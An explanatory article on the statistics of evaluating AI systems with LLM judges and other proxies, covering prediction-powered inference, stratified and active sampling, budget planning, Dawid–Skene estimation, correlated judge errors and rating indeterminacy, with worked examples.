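Extra proxy labels cannot raise the ceiling on gold-label savings because they only make the proxy's average more exact. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance in the gold scores, and only gold labels carry information about the other three-quarters. Switching to another unbiased correction would not help either, because when labels are yes-or-no and samples are random, none is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight.

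The ceiling would disappear if the evaluator already knew the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the factor would then be 1 + ρ² × (items with only a proxy label / items with a gold label), which grows without limit as proxy-only items are added. In the example, it would be about 8 instead of 1.4. But an evaluator normally has to learn the error rates from the gold set, which removes most of the gain.

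The correlation also depends on the system under test. If a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, ρ² is 0.64 and the ceiling is 2.8 for a model that is right half the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, ρ² falls to 0.25 and the ceiling to 1.3, because about two-thirds of the answers the judge rejects are correct.

### Savings of about 10% in 2018

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) tested this kind of correction in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, five years before the name PPI existed. They collected 10,000 human judgements of systems that summarised news or answered questions, and combined them with automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The metrics reduced the number of judgements needed by only 7% to 13%.

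The metrics tracked human judgement well when averaged over whole systems, but to save labels they must also track it on individual answers. For one question-answering system, the correlation on individual answers was 0.31, which limits the reduction in gold labels to about 10%. ROUGE often gave correct answers low scores because of their wording. Of the distinct answers in the study, 56% were correct but had a ROUGE score below 0.5.

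Disagreement between raters lowered the savings further. Chaganty and colleagues took the target to be the average verdict of very many raters and derived the factor

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the metric's correlation with that average, and γ is the variance between raters on the same item divided by the variance in quality between items. When workers scored the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric could have at most halved the number of ratings. When workers corrected each summary and the researchers counted the edits, γ fell to 0.36. However, each of these labels cost about $0.40 instead of $0.15, and the number of edits measures something slightly different from overall quality.

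LLM judges agree with people more closely than ROUGE does, but Dorner and colleagues note that in earlier studies using LLM judges, PPI rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50% and never doubled it.

### The factor-two limit

Their explanation is that if a judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2.

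Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the judge agrees with the truth 80% of the time. The judge is most useful if all its errors are of one kind, so suppose it rejects every wrong answer and a quarter of the right ones. It then passes 60% of all answers, all of them correct, and rejects 40%, half of them correct. The gold scores have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Once the verdicts are known, the remaining variance is 0 for the passes and 0.25 for the rejections, or 0.10 on average. The judge can therefore cut the number of gold labels needed by a factor of 0.16/0.10, or 1.6.

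The general proof has the same structure:

1. Replace each verdict with r, the share of answers with that verdict that are correct. In the example, r is 1 for a pass and 0.5 for a rejection. This cannot lower the correlation with the gold labels.
2. The variance that remains after seeing the verdicts is the average of r(1 − r).
3. Imagine somebody who guesses "correct" with probability r for each answer. The guess is wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), so the remaining variance is half of this person's error rate.
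4. If the judge makes at least as many errors as the model, so does the guesser. With a true accuracy of θ, the remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − θ)/2.
5. The gold scores have a variance of θ(1 − θ). Dividing this by (1 − θ)/2 gives a factor of at most 2θ, which is always below 2.

The limit describes the best case. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, one model's answers serve as the key, and the model under test is right whenever the key is. Then the proxy can reduce the number of gold labels needed by a factor of at most 1.125.

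Dorner and colleagues calculated the ceiling for models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU it stayed below 2, often well below, for every model except Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than its judges. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 judged Llama-3 70B, a weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's verdicts were the proxy for expert votes, the ceiling came close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it. Today's judges are much better, but so are the models they grade, and the theorem depends only on whether the judge or the model makes more mistakes.

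An evaluator can therefore save more gold labels by finding a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter of the model's error rate could in principle reduce the number of gold labels needed by a factor of 8. Such a judge is most realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised grader. A strong judge grading a weak system also makes fewer mistakes than the system, and this case is useful because many companies deploy small models to save money.

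Graded scores also help, because a judge that reports a 60% chance that an answer is right gives more information than one that simply passes it. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to MMLU answers instead of its single chosen answer, the factor rose for every model. It went slightly above 2 for Llama-3 70B but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. They also prove a version of the theorem for graded scores, so a limit remains.

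### Choosing which items to label

The limit assumes a random gold sample, but an evaluator can use the proxy to decide which items people should label. Suppose a judge is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 outputs and unsure about the other 2,000, and that 95% of the first group and half of the second are correct. The evaluator can afford 400 gold labels. In stratified sampling, the evaluator draws a separate random sample from each group (a stratum), calculates the accuracy in each, and weights the two results by 0.8 and 0.2.

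| Design | Labels, confident group | Labels, unsure group | Standard error (points) | Sample efficiency factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | About 320 | About 80 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 320 | 80 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Stratified, best division | 254 | 146 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Stratified, nearly all to the unsure group | 40 | 360 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

Proportional sampling helps because it prevents the sample from containing too many items from one group by chance. The best division gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its gold scores. That standard deviation is 0.22 in the confident group and 0.5 in the unsure one. The last row shows the effect of giving the confident group too few labels. That group makes up 80% of the pool, so a poor estimate of its accuracy makes the overall estimate poor too.

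Proportional sampling gains exactly as much here as PPI++ could have gained by using the confident/unsure split as the proxy on a simple random sample. Both methods use the same information, so combining them would add nothing. Combining them is more useful when items within a stratum still have different proxy scores. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives each stratum its own PPI++ weight, since a judge might be reliable on factual questions and poor on open-ended ones. The paper proves that in large samples this estimates an average at least as precisely as ordinary PPI++.

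#### Measured gains

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared these uses of a proxy on datasets that people had already fully labeled. They revealed only the labels that each method selected, usually a quarter of the total. The data included three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers, and human checks of 19 question-answering systems' answers against the cited evidence.

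Sorting items into ten groups by proxy score and sampling in proportion gave most of the benefit. Without the groups, the mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) was 1.07 to 1.62 times as high on the preference data, and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. Even the best linear correction, calculated with all the human labels, would have removed only another 1% to 5% of the error after grouping.

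Giving more labels to groups where the proxy's predictions were uncertain reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one of the others. In that case, the proxy gave the answers in its top group an almost 100% chance of being supported, so the method cut the group's labels from 25 to 5. People found only 77% of the group's answers supported. Making the proxy's probabilities less extreme before dividing the labels reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests, mostly because it moved the division back towards a proportional one.

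A pilot could reveal such groups, but small pilots give unreliable estimates of how much the labels vary. When Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of the labels for a pilot and divided the rest based on its results, the error was higher for all 19 systems than when they divided the labels using proxy scores alone. Averaging the two divisions gave lower error than using proxy scores alone for 17 systems, but in only one of eight tests on preference data. With averaging, the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

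#### Active sampling

Active sampling makes the decision item by item. In the method of *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024), each item has its own probability π of receiving a gold label, which is higher where the model that supplies the proxy is less certain. Every item contributes its proxy score to the average, and a labeled item also contributes

(gold − proxy) / π

Dividing by π keeps the estimate unbiased. If an item has a 10% chance of selection, its error counts ten times when it is selected and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once.

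Dividing by π also makes the method unreliable when the proxy is confident but wrong. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 99% chance of being correct, so the evaluator sets π at 2%. If the answer is labeled and turns out to be wrong, the correction is −0.99/0.02, or −49.5. In a pool of 1,000 items, this one label lowers the estimate by about five percentage points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) identifies extreme probabilities as a source of high variance and proposes a sampling rule that allows for errors in the uncertainty scores.

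Liu and colleagues found that this robust method beat random selection within the same procedure for 18 of 19 systems. But it beat proportional sampling from ten score groups for only 4 systems, and the original active method did so for 7. A paper that compares active sampling only with random sampling can therefore greatly overstate active sampling's usefulness to an evaluator who could stratify instead.

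More precise scores for each system do not always lead to better choices between systems. With 250 labels per system, allocating labels according to the proxy's uncertainty gave more precise estimates than proportional sampling for most of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system less often (97.2% of trials versus 99.1%). With 100 labels, it picked the wrong system in 14.2% of trials, versus 10.1% for proportional sampling.

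### When the gold set is small

The ceiling assumes that the evaluator knows the best λ, but in practice they estimate it from the gold set. For normally distributed scores, estimating λ multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3). This increase is negligible with 50 labels. With 5 labels, the factor is 1.5, so the correction increases the variance unless ρ² exceeds one-third. An evaluator who divides 100 labels evenly among 20 strata and fits a separate λ in each has only 5 labels per fit.

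In the preference data, a fitted correction without score groups cut the mean squared error by 5% to 38%. With ten score groups and a separate weight for each, the correction raised the error by 3% to 9%. With one weight shared across the groups, it raised the error by at most 1%. Fitting fewer weights or shrinking them towards zero limits the added error, but cannot reduce the error when grouping has already used the proxy's information.

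Shen and colleagues accept a little bias in exchange for lower variance. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate that together best fit all the labels. It restricts the judge's two rates to ranges calculated from the gold set. If the judge caught 16 of 20 failures, for example, its sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.67 and 0.87. This rules out implausible rates that happen to fit the data.

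In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when gold labels were scarce. If the constraints are wrong, an unbiased method becomes more accurate once there are enough gold labels, because its variance keeps falling while the bias from the constraints remains. The theory covers only constraints that fix the judge's error rates at single values. The experiments used ranges instead, and derived them from the same gold labels as the estimate.

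Another approach is to ignore the proxy where it is uninformative. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, call this filtered PPI. In their example, the gold score rises steadily with some feature of the items, while the proxy falls with that feature in the lower half of the items and rises with it in the upper half. The two halves cancel, so the overall correlation and the best PPI++ weight are both zero. If the evaluator uses the proxy only in the upper half, the variance falls by up to 16%. The estimate stays unbiased because the evaluator applies the same filter to the gold set and the pool. In real evaluations, the evaluator doesn't know in advance where the proxy is informative and has to learn this from the gold labels, which is hardest when there are few of them.

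### Dividing a budget

Kim turns the ceiling into a planning formula. If a study would need n* human reviews without a proxy, and an LLM rates N items, the number of reviews needed is

n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

If ρ² is 0.7 and 2,000 LLM ratings are available, 65 human reviews are enough to match the precision of 200 human reviews alone. Adding more LLM ratings could never reduce the number of human reviews needed below 60. This plan depends on the estimate of ρ², which usually comes from a small pilot. If the true value were 0.5, the same 65 reviews would give only the precision of about 126.

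Kim also works out how to divide reviews between two groups of 500 items, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match the precision of 200 reviews used without the judge, the smallest plan takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. In the cases Kim examined, dividing the reviews this way saved at most 12.9% of them, and little more than 2% when the judge's reliability differed only moderately between the groups.

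When proxy labels also cost money, the most precise division of a fixed budget has

N/n = √[ (ρ² / (1 − ρ²)) × (cost of a gold label / cost of a proxy label) ]

If ρ² is 0.5, a proxy label is not worth buying if it costs more than about 17% of the price of a gold label. This limit could rule out some judges that run as agents and spend a long time on each item.

An evaluator with $2,000 could proceed as follows:

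1. Find the cost of each kind of label. The proxy's cost should include generating any extra outputs for it to grade. Suppose an expert label costs $5 and a judged output costs one cent. The whole budget would buy 400 expert labels and no proxy.
2. Get both labels for a random pilot of 100 items and estimate ρ². If the estimate is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.63, so plan with 0.35.
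3. Use the formula to divide the budget, counting the pilot. Here it gives about 387 gold labels and 6,350 proxy labels, which should be as precise as 575 gold labels. Planning with 0.5 would have given almost the same division (383 gold labels) but a promised precision of 730, so the cautious value mainly prevents disappointment.
4. Sort the pool into groups by proxy score and choose the remaining gold items at random, so that each group's share of the gold set matches its share of the pool. Use fewer groups when labels are scarce. In one test by Liu and colleagues with 100 labels, splitting each task category into ten groups left most of them with two labels each, and five groups gave a lower error.
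5. Average the gold labels in each group and weight the averages by group size. Depart from proportional sampling, or add a PPI++ correction, only if past labels from similar evaluations show that it would have reduced the error.

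## What can be concluded without gold labels

Sometimes an evaluator cannot get gold labels. For example, nobody can count unrecorded offences, and experts may disagree about an essay with no way to settle who is right. The evaluator then cannot measure a proxy's errors directly, but may have several imperfect proxies for the same items, some knowledge of how the records were created, or a few confirmed cases. Each of these can support a conclusion if the evaluator makes assumptions that gold labels would make unnecessary.

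### Estimating error rates from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates raters' error rates from nothing but their ratings. It relies on the idea that a rater who often disagrees with the others is probably wrong more often. For yes-or-no verdicts, it works as follows:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
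3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item is positive, which gives reliable raters more weight.
4. Recalculate the rates with these probabilities in place of the guesses, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three LLM judges grade 100 answers. The last two columns of the table give the estimated probability that an answer is correct.

| Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Answers | After one round | At the end |
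|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 22 | 99% | 98% |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 15 | 95% | 96% |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | 7 | 74% | 77% |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | 6 | 34% | 60% |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 6 | 66% | 40% |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | 7 | 26% | 23% |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | 15 | 5% | 4% |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | 22 | 1% | 2% |

The majority passed 50 answers. Judge A passed 44 of them, B passed 43 and C passed 35, so the first estimates of their sensitivity are 88%, 86% and 70%. The counts are symmetrical, so the first estimates of their specificity are also 88%, 86% and 70%.

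A alone passed six answers. If such an answer is correct, A was right and the other two were wrong, which has a probability of 0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30, or 0.037. If it is incorrect, A was wrong and the others were right, which has a probability of 0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70, or 0.072. Half of all answers seem to be correct, so the chance that any one of the six is correct is 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.072), or 34%.

Using these probabilities in step 4 lowers C's estimated sensitivity from 70% to 63%. After many more rounds, the estimates settle at 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. An answer that only A passed then has a 60% chance of being correct, so the method counts it as correct even though B and C failed it.

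#### Two tests in two populations

Three judges are enough because their verdicts provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. The verdicts form eight possible patterns, whose shares add up to 100%, so seven of the shares are independent. The seven unknowns are the judges' three sensitivities, their three specificities and the share of correct answers.

Two judges produce only four patterns of verdicts, which give three independent numbers, too few to determine five unknowns. In 1980, S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed that a second population can provide the missing information when two diagnostic tests are applied to two populations with different rates of disease.

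| | One population | Two populations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent numbers in the data | 3 | 6 |
| Unknown sensitivities | 2 | 2 |
| Unknown specificities | 2 | 2 |
| Unknown rates of disease | 1 | 2 |
| Total unknowns | 5 | 6 |

The second population adds three numbers but only one unknown. It helps only if the disease rates differ, since otherwise its results would repeat those of the first. The tests must also have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. This is a strong assumption for LLM judges. If an evaluator uses easy and hard questions as the two populations, for example, a judge will probably make more mistakes on the hard ones.

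Both methods have a second, mirror-image solution in which "pass" means "incorrect". Evaluators rule it out by assuming the judges do better than chance.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Dawid–Skene and Hui–Walter also assume that judges' errors are independent given the truth. That is, among only the correct answers, or only the incorrect ones, one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under this assumption, judges agree more often than chance only because their verdicts correlate with the truth. If judges make the same mistake, the methods therefore count their agreement as evidence that they are right.

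Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct. Judges A, B and C mark 20 of the 40 incorrect answers as correct because those answers contain plausible falsehoods. They grade the other 80 correctly, and judge D grades all 100 correctly.

| Answers | Number | A, B and C | D |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | Pass | Pass |
| Plausible but incorrect | 20 | Pass | Fail |
| Obviously incorrect | 20 | Fail | Fail |

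Starting from a majority vote, Dawid–Skene estimates that 80 answers are correct and that A, B and C are perfect, although their real specificity is 50%. It also estimates that D, the only perfect judge, wrongly rejects a quarter of correct answers.

Checking the model's fit would not catch this error. Four judges give 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, so an evaluator can test whether the data match the model's predictions. But here the wrong explanation fits the verdicts exactly, while the true one fits badly because the model does not allow for three judges making the same 20 mistakes.

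#### How much independent information a panel has

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine LLM judges from seven model families. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences from a dataset called MNLI and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the gold label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this correlation, r, into the number of independent votes that n judges are worth:

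effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

For nine judges this gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/r, or 2.6.

The next table compares the panel's accuracy with what Kohli's simulations predicted for independent judges with the same individual error rates. SNLI is a similar collection of sentence pairs. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two chatbot answers.

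| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Dawid–Skene did slightly better than a majority vote on one dataset and slightly worse on two. Kohli suggests that the method misestimates error rates when judges are highly correlated. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, the expected figure would have been about 0.02%.

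Some of these mistakes may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

The best single judge matched or beat the panel, but an evaluator without gold labels cannot tell which judge is best. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel was still 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used LLMs to label shopping data, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

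#### Why different models agree on wrong answers

In Kohli's main test, using models from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. The average error correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Choosing only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased their correlation.

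*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern in 71 models' answers to MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they had different developers. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because when the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

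Models also share errors in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models. Some correlation is expected, since a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

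Asking the same model several times adds even less information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that going from one vote to five raised a small model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

An evaluator can still use disagreement between judges to find doubtful items. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1% of the time when it was not. However, the evaluator cannot use the rate of agreement as an estimate of accuracy.

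### Bounds from a plausible range of error

An evaluator can assume a range for a proxy's error rates instead of estimating them, then calculate every true score consistent with that range. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova proposed a sensitivity analysis of this kind in 2020 for fairness tests that rely on biased labels.

Suppose an LLM judge passes 72% of a model's answers, and the evaluator believes that the judge's sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of the model's accuracy is highest, at 80%, when sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity is 0.8. It is lowest, at 58%, when they are 0.95 and 0.6. The evaluator can conclude that the accuracy is between 58% and 80%, provided the assumed ranges are right. Having the judge grade more answers would not narrow these bounds, because they reflect uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity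 and specificity.

Bounds can be more useful for comparing models. Suppose the judge passes 78% of a second model's answers. If the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for both models, the second model is more accurate, whatever those rates are. If the rates may differ, the evaluator can calculate how large a difference would change the conclusion. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both models and its specificity is 0.7 for the first, the first model's accuracy is 70%. The second model's accuracy is also 70% if the judge's specificity for it is 0.5, meaning its wrong answers pass 20 percentage points more often. Such a difference is plausible, since the coding judges discussed earlier were at least that much more lenient towards stronger agents, so the higher pass rate alone does not show that the second model is better.

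#### Using cases that are almost certain

An evaluator can narrow the range by finding groups whose true labels are almost certain. Guerdan and colleagues use this idea to estimate error rates for proxies such as the cost of care. Suppose almost none of the healthiest patients have high medical need, but the proxy marks 10% of them as high-need. Its false positive rate is then about 10%. If almost all of the sickest patients have high need and the proxy marks 85% of them, its sensitivity is about 85%.

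The method trains a model to predict the proxy from patients' characteristics. The lowest predicted probability serves as the false positive rate, and the highest serves as the sensitivity. This works only if the data include patients whose need is nearly certain and if the proxy has the same error rates for everyone who receives the same treatment. Both assumptions can fail. For example, a very sick patient without access to a doctor may have low costs.

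Someone testing an LLM judge could add answers with deliberate mistakes, so that the correct verdict on them is nearly certain. But a judge that catches these mistakes may still miss the subtler ones that models make on their own.

### Modelling how the record came to exist

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) treats the true outcome as an unobserved variable and models how it produces the record. Each unknown quantity has a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is known about it before seeing the data. The model combines the priors with the records to estimate the true outcome.

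Mikhaeil and colleagues' main example uses self-reported diagnoses to predict diabetes. In their model, each person has an unobserved severity of disease, and a doctor diagnoses diabetes only when the severity passes a threshold, which is higher for people without health insurance. Earlier research estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes had no diagnosis, compared with 16% of insured ones, and they set the thresholds to match. They also assumed that nobody receives a false diagnosis.

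Suppose 84% of insured people with diabetes report a diagnosis, compared with 71% of uninsured people with diabetes. If 10% of each group report a diagnosis, the true rates are 10/0.84, or 11.9%, among insured people and 10/0.71, or 14.1%, among uninsured people. A model trained on diagnoses alone would treat the two groups as equally likely to have diabetes.

The survey data included blood sugar measurements, so the researchers could check their predictions. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk. The Bayesian model did about as well as one trained on the true outcomes. It did not need new gold labels, but it used earlier estimates of how many people had undiagnosed diabetes, which researchers could get only by testing for it.

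#### What more records cannot settle

Without such research, part of the answer comes from the prior alone. Mikhaeil and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which arrests depend on both offending and local policing. Let α be the direct effect of heavier policing on arrests, β the relationship between policing and offending, and γ the effect of offending on arrests. The data reveal only the combination

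α + βγ

Suppose α + βγ equals 0.3 and γ is 0.4. The arrest records then fit equally well whether offending is unrelated to policing (β = 0, α = 0.3) or rises with it (β = 0.5, α = 0.1). Collecting more arrest records would not help to distinguish between the two.

When the priors for β and γ were centred on the true values, the model predicted simulated offending almost as well as one trained on the offences themselves, and its errors were unrelated to neighbourhood policing. With a wrong value of β, it again made systematic errors for heavily policed areas.

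The model improves on ordinary regression by making these assumptions explicit. A researcher can use a wide prior, which makes the predictions suitably uncertain, or try several values and see whether the decision changes. Unlike simple bounds, the model also gives a probability for each possible answer. But where the data cannot distinguish between answers, these probabilities reflect only the researcher's prior beliefs.

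### Using only confirmed positives

Some reviewers confirm good answers but never label bad ones. For example, a company might keep a file of chatbot answers its experts approved and leave the rest unreviewed. Researchers call methods for such data positive-unlabeled learning.

Confirmed positives can reveal a judge's sensitivity. If a judge passes 180 of 200 confirmed correct answers, its sensitivity is about 0.9. They contain no information about specificity, but sensitivity alone sets an upper limit on the model's accuracy. The correct answers that the judge passes cannot outnumber all the answers it passes, so

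true accuracy ≤ pass rate / sensitivity

If the judge passes at least 90% of correct answers, a pass rate of 72% means that accuracy is at most 0.72/0.9, or 80%. There is no useful lower limit, because the judge might be passing many incorrect answers.

The calculation requires the confirmed answers to be a random sample of all correct answers. If the experts approved mostly clear, easy answers, the judge's sensitivity on them might be 0.96, which would give a limit of 75%. The calculation would then wrongly rule out a true accuracy of 78%.

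Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use preferences that people have confirmed to correct a judge's individual verdicts. Their method represents each pair of answers by a list of numbers describing how the preferred answer differs from the other. It then matches some of the judge's unreviewed verdicts to similar confirmed preferences and reverses any verdict that matches poorly.

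Zhang and colleagues report that this improves agreement with human preferences. Their proof assumes that people's preferences share a direction in this numerical space and that the judge's mistakes do not, so a correct but unusual preference could look like an error. The proof also requires that the share of the judge's verdicts the evaluator matches be no larger than the share that agree with people, which is unknown without gold labels.

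### When several ratings are defensible

All the methods so far assume that each item has one true label, even if nobody can observe it. This assumption fails for some items, such as a sarcastic comment that might be toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how such items affect the choice of an LLM judge.

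Evaluators usually ask raters to pick one option, which is called forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which raters select every option they consider reasonable. Forced choice hides the difference between a rater who is sure a comment is harmless and one who could accept either label but has to choose.

Suppose people consider 60 of 100 comments harmless, 20 toxic, and 20 open to either reading. When forced to choose, they call the ambiguous comments harmless. Judge A understands all 100 comments as people do, but calls the ambiguous ones toxic when forced to choose. Judge B gets 10 of the clear comments wrong and sees only the harmless reading of the ambiguous ones.

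| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement with people, forced choice | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement with people, response sets | 100% | 70% |

Forced choice makes B look better than A, although A interprets the comments perfectly. A company that wants to flag every comment that could reasonably be called toxic should choose A.

The same forced-choice data can fit very different views among raters. Suppose 30% of raters call a comment "toxic" and the other 70% call it "harmless". If everyone who answered "harmless" rejects "toxic", then 30% of raters consider "toxic" reasonable. But if three in ten of those who answered "harmless" would also have accepted "toxic", the share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51%. A company that removes comments when at least half of raters find "toxic" reasonable would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

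Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial LLMs. Judges selected by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In one task, a forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points.

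Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They varied their assumption about how often people would have accepted another option, taking the range from the LLMs' behaviour, which differed widely between models and tasks. The results show that forced choice can lead to a bad selection, but not how often it does with real raters.

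The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Where that is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. An evaluator who already has forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to estimate how people choose when several answers seem reasonable. In their experiments, collecting both for 100 items worked almost as well as having raters select every reasonable answer for all items.
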